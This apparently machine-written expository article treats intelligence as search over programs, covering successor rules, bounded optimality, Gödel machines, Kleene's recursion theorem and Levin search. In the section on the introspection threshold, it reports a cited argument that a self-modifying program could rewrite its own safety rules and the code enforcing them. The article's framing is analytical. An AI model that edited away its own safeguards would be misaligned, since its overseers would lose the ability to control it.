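# Intelligence as search over programs: the program an agent runs and the rule that chooses the next one

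## What it means to search over programs

Program search is the task of finding a program that meets some requirement, out of all the programs a machine could run. The requirement may be a test to pass, a logical formula to satisfy or a score to maximize. Human programmers do this by hand. Computer scientists have long asked how a machine could do it, and some think a good enough answer would amount to artificial intelligence.

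An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on them. At any moment it runs one program, its current program, which determines how it responds to inputs. Later it may run a different one, and some rule has to determine which. On the view examined here, intelligence lies largely in how well that rule chooses. Making this view precise requires a few ideas from the theory of computation.

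### Functions, programs and the universal machine

A computable function is a mapping from inputs to outputs that some program can calculate. The usual definition of a program comes from a paper Alan Turing published in 1936, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets it out. A Turing machine has finitely many states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. Its program is a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, which way to move one square, and which state to enter next. A function is Turing-computable if some such program calculates it, no matter how much time or tape it takes. Most computer scientists accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can solve every computable problem.

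The function is what the machine computes, and the program is how. Here are two ways to add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```
A(n) = 1 + 2 + ... + n
B(n) = n × (n + 1) / 2
```

A and B give the same answer for every n, so they compute the same function, but they are different programs. A needs n − 1 additions, while B needs one addition, one multiplication and one division whatever n is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) likewise defines the factorial both as a product and by recursion. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, because one can always add instructions that do nothing. A search over programs therefore moves through a very redundant space, where a step may change only the running time and not the answers.

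Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, a single program that runs any other program from its description. To write programs as data, he turned states and symbols into strings of letters, and the letters into digits. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, leave it blank, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDRDAA, and then 31335311. The universal machine keeps the program's description on one part of its tape. On another part, it records the described machine's tape contents, head position and state. At each step, it finds the rule that applies to the latest record and writes the next one, using only operations that copy, mark, erase and compare symbols.

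Program search depends on programs being text that another program can read, edit and run. Each program also has a number, so a search could in principle try them all in a fixed order, which is the idea behind Levin search.

### The loop

Write $p(t)$ for the current program at step $t$ and $h(t)$ for the record so far, which can include past inputs, actions, scores and earlier programs. A successor rule $M$ takes both and returns the next program:

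$$p(t+1) = M(p(t), h(t))$$

The formula allows $M$ to return the program it received unchanged. $M$ usually has two operations, proposal and acceptance. Proposal generates a candidate program, and acceptance determines whether the candidate replaces the current program, goes into an archive for later use, or is discarded. Acceptance normally uses an evaluator, which is whatever assigns a score to a program.

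Suppose the task is to sum the numbers from 1 to n and the current program is A. The evaluator compares each candidate's answers with A's on a few inputs, then times it. The proposal step first offers n² / 2, which fails because it gives 2 for n = 2, where the right answer is 3. It then offers B, which matches A on every input and runs faster, so B replaces A. Suppose instead that the proposal step had first offered n² − n + 1, and the evaluator had tested only n = 1 and n = 2. This candidate gives the correct answers, 1 and 3, for those inputs, but for n = 3 it gives 7 instead of 6. The loop would have installed a broken program. The formula for $M$ does not guarantee that the programs get better, which depends on how the proposal step and the evaluator work.

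*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a search over programs built from rules and simpler components. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, had extracted 125 of these rules from records of training tasks. The search starts from a seed program. Each proposed edit inserts, removes or moves one component, or changes its settings, and must pass a type check. In each round, the search runs up to six of the most promising unexplored candidates twice on a fixed batch of tasks and averages the results. Most of the computation goes into this evaluation. In the tool search experiment, scoring only nine programs took 29,412 calls to one of the system's language models.

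A single current program is not essential either. *M$^\star$* (2026), a system that evolves the code with which an AI agent manages its memory, keeps a pool of programs, because a search that keeps updating one program can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse. In each round it draws a parent $P_i$ from the pool with probability

$$\Pr(P_i) = \frac{\exp(J(P_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(J(P_j)/\tau)}$$

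where $J$ is the program's score on validation tasks and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. With $\tau$ at 0.1, a program that scores 0.6 becomes a parent about 2.7 times as often as one that scores 0.5. A coding agent then modifies the parent, and the child joins the pool. Acceptance here is lenient, since a weak child still gets in, and the selection pressure comes at the next draw. In the notation above, the pool belongs to $h(t)$.

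*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes program search in a general form, with a space of runnable programs, an evaluator that maps each program to a fitness value, and a language model that generates candidates and so confines the search to programs that are plausible under the model. The framework also allows a second map, from a program to a description of its behaviour. It calls the code the genotype and the behaviour the phenotype, after the biological terms for genes and traits. This distinction is close to the one between a program and its function, and a search may need to track both because many differently written programs can do the same thing.

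### What stays fixed and where the search stops

Each of these systems has an ultimate program, the part that is never rewritten and that controls, directly or through what it produces, which program runs next. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* it includes the scoring procedure, the stopping rule and the code that orders the candidates. Edits to the candidates cannot change any of these.

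Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same arrangement in nature. Species evolve, and each adaptation opens the way to others, but this depends on what he calls the "protected interpreter" of natural selection, which the evolution of species does not rewrite. He notes a few exceptions, such as sexual recombination, which changed how evolution searches. Human science likewise accumulates through the work of brains whose basic structure stays the same. Yudkowsky contrasts both cases with an AI that could redesign itself down to the machine code. At first the machine code would still be fixed, and later only the laws of physics would be, but neither would be doing the optimizing.

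To be the ultimate program, something has to stay fixed and also influence which program is chosen. A processor stays the same whatever software it runs, and so does Turing's universal machine, but neither qualifies because neither makes any program more likely to be chosen than another.

An end program is a program $p^*$ that the successor rule never replaces once the search has reached it, so $M(p^*, h) = p^*$ for every record $h$ that can follow. It is different from the ultimate program, although the word "ultimate" can suggest an end program. The end program is one of the candidates, whereas the ultimate program chooses among them and may never be a candidate itself. A system can also have an ultimate program and no end program, as in natural selection, which has produced no final organism.

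The program a search ends with is not necessarily a good one. The search in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* halts after three rounds without improvement, or when it has used up its evaluation budget. It then compares the candidates it has reached and picks the one with the highest pass rate on a separate set of validation tasks, but a program one edit away could still be better.

Names for the two levels vary by field. Papers on self-improving AI agents tend to call them the task agent and the meta agent, Yudkowsky calls them the object level and the meta level, and machine-learning researchers usually call them the hypothesis and the learner. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, show that these labels are relative. A learning algorithm takes in data and returns a predictor, so it acts as the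 successor rule for predictors. But an automated machine-learning tool searches among learning algorithms, so each one is a candidate for that tool. Most such tools alternate between generating a candidate and evaluating it on held-out data, which is the same loop of proposal and acceptance one level up. The line between $M$ and $p$ is also partly a matter of description, since one can treat the two together as a single program.

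### The program to aim for

A search over programs needs a target, and "the program that acts best" is ambiguous. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces the ambiguity to a confusion between agent functions and agent programs. An agent function maps each history of percepts, everything the agent has observed so far, to an action, but does not specify how to compute that action. An agent program is code that runs on a particular machine. The machine acts as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, it takes the program, the program's internal state and the latest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action. If the program has not finished computing, the action may be to do nothing.

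Every agent program produces some agent function, but on a machine of limited speed, some agent functions have no program that can produce them on time. Russell and Subramanian call a function feasible for a machine if some program on that machine implements it. Feasibility is much stricter than computability because the program must deliver the right output when it is due, not just eventually.

In chess, the perfectly rational player, by the classical definition, makes whatever move maximizes its expected points against its opponents. A program that searches the game to the end can find the best move in any position, but under tournament rules it would lose on time, so it does not implement the perfect player's function. Russell and Subramanian claim that no possible program on a standard personal computer implements it. Asking the agent to choose the best sequence of computations before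 each move doesn't help much, since making that choice also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

Their remedy is to optimize over programs. Let $K$ be the machine, $L_K$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, K, \mathbf{E})$ the expected utility of running program $l$ on $K$, averaged over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ according to their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is

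$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in L_K} V(l, K, \mathbf{E})$$

or, in words, the program with the highest expected utility among those the machine can run. A machine with 8 megabytes of memory holds $2^{26}$ bits and hence $2^{2^{26}}$ possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. That is finite, so at least one of them is the best at tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian remark that they are not yet ready to announce which.

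Some smaller cases have been solved, and one is small enough to search by hand. An agent has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent then acts on the best answer it has finished. A program is an order in which to run the procedures. If the agent runs them in the order first, second, third, the deadline falls between seconds 2 and 7 with probability 0.5, and the agent gets 0.2. The deadline falls after second 7 with probability 0.3, and the agent gets 0.5. The third procedure never finishes before the deadline. The expected value of this program is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

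If no procedure runs twice, there are fifteen such programs. The third procedure makes the best decisions, but running it alone is worth only 0.21 because it finishes before the deadline three times in ten. The second procedure alone is worth 0.25, the same as the full sequence. Running the quick procedure first provides a fallback but delays the better answer by 2 seconds, and the two effects cancel exactly. No program does better than 0.25, and seven of the fifteen reach it. So the bounded-optimal program need not be unique, and it need not contain the best decision procedure. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the third procedure alone would be the best program.

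This makes the bounded-optimal program a natural target for program search, since the definition ranges over the same programs that the loop searches. There are two conditions. First, the designer, not the agent, sets the utility function and the probabilities of the environments. In practice an evaluator with a limited batch of tasks stands in for $V$, and the program that is best on the batch may not be best by $V$. Second, the formula doesn't count the time spent on the maximization, because the designer does it before the agent starts. An agent that looks for its own successor while it works has to use time it also needs for acting. Bounded optimality defines the best program but leaves open whether any practical search would find it.

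### The thesis that intelligence is program search

*Program Search as a Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Kaiser, 2007), a chapter in the volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, explicitly defends the strong claim that program search covers what people mean by intelligence. Łukasz Kaiser starts from the difficulty of defining intelligence mathematically. He considers its core to be learning new ways to solve problems, given only the goal, and treats knowledge and any specific method as secondary. By the Church-Turing thesis, any method for solving a problem is a Turing machine. The conditions a solution must meet can be written as a formula in first-order logic. For sorting cards, the formula would require the machine to return the same cards in the right order, and could add that a faster machine is better. The formula can also include past experience.

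Solving a problem then means finding a machine $m$ that satisfies a formula $\varphi$. In general, no procedure can determine whether such a machine exists, so Kaiser requires the search to return a proof of $\varphi(m)$ along with $m$. He also assumes that some machine with such a proof exists. Under this assumption, listing all machines and proofs and checking them in turn is certain to find a solution. Learning means improving the search procedure so that later problems of a similar kind take less time.

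Representing methods as programs is attractive because it is so general, but that generality is also its weakness. If every method is a program, then any discovery of a method is the discovery of a program, whether it is made by a genius or by a machine that tries every string in order. The two searches differ in how many candidates they must try and how much time and memory each trial takes. The Church-Turing thesis does not address this difference because it deliberately ignores time and memory. Kaiser acknowledges that the enumeration would take an enormous time to reach any useful level of efficiency, and he devotes most of his chapter to a model of programs and proofs meant to be usable in practice.

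Requiring proof also narrows the claim. Kaiser defends the requirement by arguing that an agent normally faces solvable problems and should be able to see that a solution is correct. He sets aside cases where the agent cannot find a solution or knows nothing about its correctness. In those cases, the agent has to do something else, such as ask another agent for help. Yet much of the behaviour we call intelligent happens without proof, when the goal is vague and there is little evidence.

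People who write about AI alignment use a looser version of the thesis that keeps the idea of program search but drops the formal logic. In this version, evolution is a search over genomes, machine learning is a search over trained neural networks, and software engineering is a search that people carry out with some idea of where to look. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows how much these searches differ in efficiency. Trying programs blindly takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the program sought, while machine learning finds very large networks in far less time than that. Critics argue that this view emphasises the wrong thing, because an agent spends most of its effort modelling the world, and its own behaviour is a small part of that model. A defender can correctly answer that the world model is itself part of the program. But "program" then covers everything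 inside the agent, and the thesis explains little until someone specifies how $M$ proposes candidates and on what grounds it accepts them.

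## Whether the current program and its successor rule are really separate

If we treat the current program $p$ and the successor rule $M$ together as one program, then an agent that rewrites its own program is also a single fixed program that works on changing data. This is called the interpreter argument, after interpreters, which are programs that read and run other programs. The argument is correct, but for some purposes one description is more useful than the other.

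### One fixed program with changing data

Suppose an agent receives a number x and should return x + 3. It starts with the program "return x + 1". Its successor rule raises the added number by 1 after each wrong answer and leaves the program unchanged after a correct one.

| Round | Input | Right answer | Current program | Its answer | Errors so far | x + 1 + (errors so far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
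| 1 | 5 | 8 | x + 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 + 1 + 0 = 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | x + 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | x + 3 | 10 | 2 | 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | x + 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 + 1 + 2 = 7 |

The agent runs the programs x + 1, x + 2 and x + 3 in turn. The last column uses one fixed function, $G(x, e) = x + 1 + e$, where $e$ is the number of errors before the current round. The answers agree in every round because each error raises the added number by 1, so after $e$ errors the current program adds $1 + e$. Someone who sees only the inputs and the answers cannot tell whether the agent rewrites its code or keeps a counter.

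The same translation works for any computable successor rule. The agent starts with some program $p(0)$, and $M$ and the record determine every later one. A fixed program can take the record, apply $M$ step by step to recover $p(t)$, and run $p(t)$ on the new input, just as Turing's universal machine runs any program from its description. The record must contain everything that influenced $M$, including any random numbers. This also holds for agents that get their new programs from a language model, because, as Sunehag (2026) notes in *From Grind to Grasp*, the inputs, the numerical operations and the random number generator's seed and state together determine everything the model generates.

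The Gödel machine, a well-known design proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, already has this form. It is an agent that rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives a formal version in which the machine's whole state is a string of bits and its software is one stretch of that string. A hardwired function $F$ takes this state and the state of the environment and produces the machine's next state. The machine can replace all of its software, but $F$ stays the same at every step.

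On a processor, program and data can be hard to separate. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) gives the example of `mov`, a processor instruction that writes a value to a location. It changes the program if that location holds part of one of the program's instructions, but changes only data if the location is a register, a small store for values in use. An interpreter complicates this further, because the text it runs is data to the processor and a program to the interpreter.

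The translation also works in reverse, since fixing $e$ at 0, 1 and 2 in $G(x, e)$ gives the three one-input programs in the table. *Self-checking Logical Agents* (2021) describes agents in general this way, with an initial program $P_0$ that turns into $P_1$, then $P_2$, and so on as events happen and the agent acts. When the agent adopts a goal, for example, its program changes into a version with a plan for that goal ready to run. Another engineer might say that the agent had updated its memory. Under this description, any agent whose memory affects its behaviour modifies itself, so "self-modifying" alone does not identify a special kind of agent.

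### What the distinction is still good for

Two agents that give the same answers can differ in which of their parts can change. $G$ can only add a whole number to its input, because only the counter changes. An agent that stores its program as text could come to compute 2x if its successor rule proposed that program. So it matters what the successor rule can write to. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) finds that most self-evolving systems leave the programming language, the permissions, the compiler, the evaluator or the underlying model's weights fixed. Even in Hyperagents, which puts the task-solving code and the code that modifies it into one editable program, the tasks, the choice of parents and the evaluation stay fixed, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

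How long a change lasts also matters. Most of a coding agent's edits only finish the task at hand. A different paper with the same main title, *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), counts an edit as self-evolution only if it persists and changes how the agent solves later tasks.

The two descriptions can also require different amounts of work. If the agent in the table keeps only a raw log, it has to recount its errors every round as the log grows. It avoids the recount if it keeps a counter or writes the new number into its code. Sunehag calculates the difference for a similar task, reporting whether a growing string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Starting afresh on a string of length $n$ takes $n + 1$ units of work, while a system that has kept its previous answer and its place in the string needs only 2. Over $N$ tasks, the totals are $N(N+3)/2$ and $2N$, or 5,150 and 200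 when $N$ is 100.

The system can also store a better procedure. Sunehag's example is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps $T$ is a power of two, most of the terms cancel, and the answer is the sum of two starting cells, the cell itself and the one $T$ places to its right. A short program that uses this fact only has to move along the row and add once. To measure either kind of saving, Sunehag swaps one stored component, keeps everything else fixed and compares the least work needed for the task. The result doesn't depend on whether the component is called program or data.

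*Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, distinguishes adapting from self-improving. Adapting means using past observations to find better actions for the same situation, while self-improving means finding the same action sooner through internal changes. Self-improving in this sense does not help an agent in the usual theoretical model, where the agent and the environment take turns and each stops while the other computes. The paper instead models them as two finite-state machines that run in step. In every cycle, each machine reads the other's last output, moves to its next state and produces an output. While the agent works on an answer, the environment keeps running and receives the agent's previous or provisional one, so finding the answer sooner can help.

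Suppose the agent in the table has reached x + 3 but computes it by adding 1 three times, one addition per cycle. Replacing these steps with a single addition is self-improvement, whereas the earlier move from x + 1 to x + 3 was adaptation. The replacement changes none of the agent's final answers, and the agent gains nothing from it if the environment waits. If the environment advances every cycle, the slower version sends two outdated outputs before each correct one.

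This distinction does not refute the interpreter argument. The machines in this framework have fixed transition rules, so what Zimmermann and colleagues call internal self-modification is a change of state under an unchanged program. An answer that arrives sooner also changes the sequence of outputs, so if the description of the agent's function includes timing, as it does for Russell and Subramanian, both kinds of progress are better actions.

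Their definition of the best agent, which they call a Gödel agent, likewise ignores what goes on inside. Let $S(A, E)$ be the score of agent $A$ in environment $E$. The agent's loss in $E$ is how far it falls short of the best score that any agent in the family gets there, and a Gödel agent has the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{A}\ \max_{E}\ \Big[\max_{A'} S(A', E) - S(A, E)\Big]$$

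In a preliminary simulation with 500 random environments and 100,000 random agents of each size, agents with more states had a lower worst-case loss, though each added state eventually helped less. The agents were fixed machines, so the simulation did not test whether agents that rewrite themselves do better.

Where an agent keeps its changes also determines what happens when it loses its memory. If someone erases the counter in $G$, the agent goes back to x + 1 and makes two more errors before it recovers. An agent that had written x + 3 into its code and lost only its log would keep answering correctly. If its program were damaged but its log were intact, it could replay $M$ to recover the program. Sunehag suggests testing a stored component by deleting it and measuring how much more work the same task needs. If the work does not change, the system may have another copy or another method,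 or it may never have needed the component.

### Rules that govern rules

If $M$ can change too, something, say $M_2$, must determine its next version. If $M_2$ can change, it needs an $M_3$, and so on without end.

A fixed bottom layer stops the regress. *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine* (2018) treats such a layer as unavoidable because no system can program itself from scratch. In its account, people have to write a core by hand, and self-programming begins above it. This core is an ultimate program only if it affects which program comes next. Otherwise, something else has to choose the next rule.

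Self-reference stops the regress without a separate top rule. One program contains both the code that does the task and the code that produces the successor. Writing $\mathrm{run}(p;\ \ldots)$ for the result of running $p$ on some inputs, the loop becomes

$$p(t+1) = \mathrm{run}\big(p(t);\ p(t), h(t)\big)$$

The program takes its own text as an input and returns the next program, which may produce its successors in a different way. A change to the rule is therefore another change to $p$, and $M_2$ is unnecessary. In the Gödel machine, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a proof that a rewrite is useful also covers the later rewrites affected by it, so the machine does not need a separate level of proof for each of them.

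The interpreter argument still applies to such a system. The first program $p(0)$ and the record determine everything that follows, so "start from $p(0)$, replay the record, run the result" is a fixed program that determines all the later ones. In that sense the system still has an ultimate program. But the machine may have overwritten every line of $p(0)$, in which case the fixed program correctly describes the agent's history but is not stored in its memory. A designer who wants a rule to stay in force needs a part that the agent cannot write to, and the description does not provide one.

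The formula also assumes that a program can get hold of its own text. This looks impossible without outside help, since a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more. The way round this is to store a template that the program can expand. The following line of Python prints itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The string `c` is a template for the whole line, and `%r` marks where the string itself goes. The final command inserts `c` into itself. Programmers call such a program a quine.

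Zhang and colleagues match the parts of a quine with those of a self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann began to design in the 1940s. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, a controller, and a blueprint of these three parts. The controller starts the copier, then gives one blueprint to the constructor and attaches the other to the new machine. Because the machine uses the blueprint both as instructions and as something to copy, the blueprint need not contain a description of itself.

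### Kleene's recursion theorem

The general result behind these constructions is Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem. Case had used von Neumann's construction to understand the theorem, and he recalls in *Directions for Computability Theory Beyond Pure Mathematical* that Kleene told him of doing the reverse.

In words, take any computable rule that turns programs into programs and always returns a result. At least one program computes the same function after the rule has changed it as it did before. In symbols, let $\varphi_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, which is undefined wherever $p$ runs for ever, and let $\simeq$ mean that two programs give the same output, or no output, on every input. Whatever total computable rule $f$ one picks, at least one program $e$ then satisfies

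$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The proof is short. For any program $u$, let $d(u)$ be the text of a program that does the following on input $x$: run $u$ on its own text, treat the result as a program, and run that program on $x$. Writing down $d(u)$ is always possible, even if running it would never end, so $d$ is total and computable. The function that takes $u$ to $f(d(u))$ is then computable too, and some program $v$ computes it. Let $e = d(v)$. On input $x$, $e$ first runs $v$ on $v$, which gives $f(d(v))$, or $f(e)$. It then runs $f(e)$ on $x$. So $e$ does exactly what $f(e)$ does:

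$$\varphi_e = \varphi_{d(v)} \simeq \varphi_{\varphi_v(v)} = \varphi_{f(d(v))} = \varphi_{f(e)}$$

The theorem lets a program obtain its own code. Suppose we want a program to compute $g(p, x)$, where $g$ is computable, $p$ is the program's own text and $x$ is its input. Let $f(p)$ be the text of a program that computes $g(p, x)$ with $p$ fixed. The theorem then gives a program $e$ with $\varphi_e(x) \simeq g(e, x)$. If $g$ returns $p$, then $e$ is a quine. Case compares this to a program looking in a mirror and using the exact image of its code as data. He says there is no infinite regress because the copy is outside the program.

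A program does not improve just because it has its own code. Case describes a sequence of machines, each building the next, that returns to the first machine after any chosen number of generations. He also describes a sequence that ends in a machine that cannot build another, though all the machines in it have the same computing abilities. Not every programming system supports this kind of self-reference. Case cites a theorem by Jim Royer showing that some systems with a universal program support a constructive form of Kleene's theorem but not if-then-else branching, while others support branching but not that form of the theorem.

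With a fixed record $h$, the successor rule $M(p, h)$ turns programs into programs. The other consequence is that if this rule always returns a result, it leaves the behaviour of some program unchanged. This doesn't mean that self-improvement must end in a finished program.

In the worked case, the natural way to extend the rule to all programs is to have it turn $p$ into "run $p$, then add 1" after an error. By the theorem, some program gives the same output with the extra 1 as without it. No number equals itself plus 1, so this program runs forever on every input and never outputs a number. It is useless, and the agent never reaches it on its way from x + 1 to x + 3. The theorem also doesn't explain why the agent stops at x + 3. It stops there because x + 3 produces no errors, and the rule changes a program only after an error.

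Even a useful fixed point might not be an end program. The theorem covers one record at a time, and $M$ may act differently on the next one. It also guarantees only that the behaviour stays the same, so $M$ may replace $e$ with a different text and then treat that text differently at the next step. The theorem does not cover a successor rule that tests candidates by running them with no time limit, because some candidates never halt and the rule then returns nothing.

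### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to propose a threshold for self-improvement. Von Neumann thought that machines below a minimum size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the counterpart for AI is introspection, by which they mean a system's ability to simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. They make no claim about conscious experience. A program of this type reads its own source, simulates it for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the simulation and outputs a modified source. The step limit ensures that the simulation ends.

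The argument requires a program $\omega$ that *outputs* $g(\omega)$, its own edited version, where $g$ simulates, evaluates and modifies a program. The mirror form of Kleene's theorem provides one. The paper's central equation, $\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{g(\omega)}$, does not quite describe this program. Taken literally, it means that $\omega$ behaves exactly like its edited version, so the edit does not change its behavior. The results in the paper's appendix do not depend on the equation, because the definitions there have each program output its successor directly.

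One of those results concerns a finite system that can compute and carry out any edit to its own code. If the system gets none of that code from outside, it must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for expanding that description. An agent that reads its own source files through an operating system gets its code from outside, so the theorem covers it only if the operating system counts as part of the agent.

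According to another theorem, such a program can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications. In the proof, the program steps through all strings in order, in a part of its text that holds stored data, until it reaches the target, which it then installs. The evaluator used in the proof accepts everything, so the result doesn't show whether a search for improvements would reach the same target. The proof also introduces whatever modifying operators it needs, although by the paper's definition each program runs the operators it already has. A program whose modifier always returns its input unchanged can never become a different program. The proof therefore supports only the claim that a program in this format can reach any source code if it has the right operators.

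Zhang and colleagues conclude from this theorem that an unconditional safety guarantee has to sit outside everything the program can write to, because some series of edits can rewrite any safety rule in the program's source, along with the code that enforces it. The conclusion holds even on the weaker reading of the theorem, since a designer who cannot predict which operators the agent will end up with cannot rule out operators that remove the safeguard.

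The appendix also shows that no procedure can decide in general whether a successor is an improvement. Another proof shows that these programs are equivalent to Gödel machines if the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them.

The threshold is a conjecture. In its informal version, attempts at self-improvement stall or degrade below some level of self-modelling, and each round brings real gains at or above that level. The more careful version is that a system can keep modifying itself only if it starts with the introspective architecture, and Zhang and colleagues add that this would not guarantee better performance. None of the theorems gives the level or a way to measure it. A one-line quine already has the required description and the means of expanding it, but it doesn't improve at anything. If there is a threshold, most of the difficulty probably lies in evaluating and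 choosing changes, which the theorems leave open.

The application to language models is tentative too. After reviewing published experiments, Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models show only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial and unreliable self-knowledge. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, but a study of 21 models found no sign of such privileged access to themselves. Zhang and colleagues also argue that there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights. This matters most if the weights need to improve. An agent can rewrite the code around a model without access to the weights, but Zhang and colleagues regard this as only partial self-modification. Sunehag points out that people who say a model knows something sometimes mean its weights and sometimes the whole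 workflow around it, and whether the model counts as knowing it can depend on which they mean.

### Short programs and complex agents

Even if every agent is one fixed program, an agent with a short program need not be simple. In his essay *Paradigms for computation*, Cole Wyeth explains that a short program can treat the beginning of its input as the description of a learning algorithm, however complex, and then run that algorithm. Wyeth is responding to an easy misuse of a theorem by Shane Legg, which limits how well a simple algorithm can predict. He argues that there is no hard division between an algorithm and its input.

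He thinks that large language models get around the limit in this way. A model is trained on a huge amount of data, so by the time it learns something from a prompt, it is already a very complicated algorithm. Randomized algorithms are a milder case. The program is finite, but it also uses coin flips, usually more of them for longer inputs, so the full description of what the machine does grows with the input.

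Wyeth also doubts that the classical theory of computation reveals much about the limits of learning machines. He thinks its founders gave little thought to large, messy inputs or to algorithms that usually work but sometimes fail. Kleene's theorem partly supports his doubt, because it applies equally to a successor rule that learns from its record and to one that adds 1 to everything, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

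An estimate of an agent's complexity therefore has to include the data that steers its behaviour as well as its fixed program. For the agent in the table, that data is one small number. For an agent whose successor rule calls a language model, it includes all of the model's weights, even if the rule itself is only a page of code.

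## Searching all programs in a fixed order

A successor rule can solve a problem with no information about it except a way to check answers. It runs every possible program and checks each output. Factoring suits this approach because answers are easy to check. It takes some work to discover that 829,348,951 is the product of the primes 7,919 and 104,729, but a single multiplication confirms it.

The search has to divide its time among many programs rather than finish each one before it starts the next, because some programs run forever and no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

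### Levin search

In 1973, Leonid Levin published a way to divide running time among programs. Levin search gives each program of length $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of that time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. To keep the shares from adding up to more than 1, the search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 meet this condition, and their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

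A computer that does one thing at a time can approximate these shares in phases, on a schedule that Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes:

1. In phase $i$, run each program shorter than $i$ bits from its beginning, for $2^{i-l}$ steps.
2. Check every output, and stop if one is correct.
3. Otherwise start phase $i+1$, which gives each program twice as many steps.

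Because the shares add up to at most 1, phase $i$ costs at most $2^i$ steps.

Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets one step in every $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, so the search needs about 1.05 billion steps. With the phases, the program gets 512 steps in phase 29, which is too few, and 1,024 in phase 30, which is enough. Phase 30 costs up to 1.07 billion steps and all the earlier phases together cost no more than that, so restarting at most doubles the bill. In general, a solver of length $l$ that needs $t$ steps turns up within about $2^l \times t$ steps. Ten more bits multiply the cost by 1,024:

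| Length of the solver | Steps, if the solver needs 1,000 | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 billion | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 1.07 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 36 years |

Adding one bit to the solver's length increases the search time as much as doubling the solver's running time does. The search therefore finishes a 10-bit program that takes a million steps at about the same time as a 20-bit program that takes a thousand. It requires no advance information about the solver's length or speed.

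For a class of problems, such as factoring numbers of any size, the best solver is one fixed program, so $2^l$ is a constant. Levin search is then as fast as the best solver up to a constant factor. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare how running times grow, but this one is too large to ignore. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider $2^{500}$ finite."

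The method works well when there are few candidates. Schmidhuber's example is a planning program that can explore its options depth-first or breadth-first. Breadth-first search is often better, but it may run out of memory and have to use a disk, which can make it 10,000 times slower. A program that gives each search half the time takes at most about twice as long as the faster one would alone.

### Solomonoff's weights

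In the 1960s, before Levin's paper, Ray Solomonoff used program length to predict sequences. He gave each program of $l$ bits the weight $2^{-l}$, which is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. He treated this weight as a degree of belief, whereas Levin search uses it as the program's share of time.

To predict the next bit of a sequence, the method takes every program whose output begins with the bits seen so far and separately adds up the weights of those that continue with 0 and those that continue with 1. Suppose only three programs fit the data. One has 5 bits and predicts 0, and the other two have 7 bits each and predict 1. Their weights are 4/128, 1/128 and 1/128, so the probability of a 0 is 4/6, or about 67%. If the next bit is a 1, the method discards the 5-bit program and keeps the other two.

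The method never selects a current program. A rule that always used the shortest program that fits would assign no probability to a 1 here, while Solomonoff's mixture gives it a probability of one in three. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the main result, that the mixture very rapidly learns to predict any sequence from a computable probability distribution without needing to know which distribution it is.

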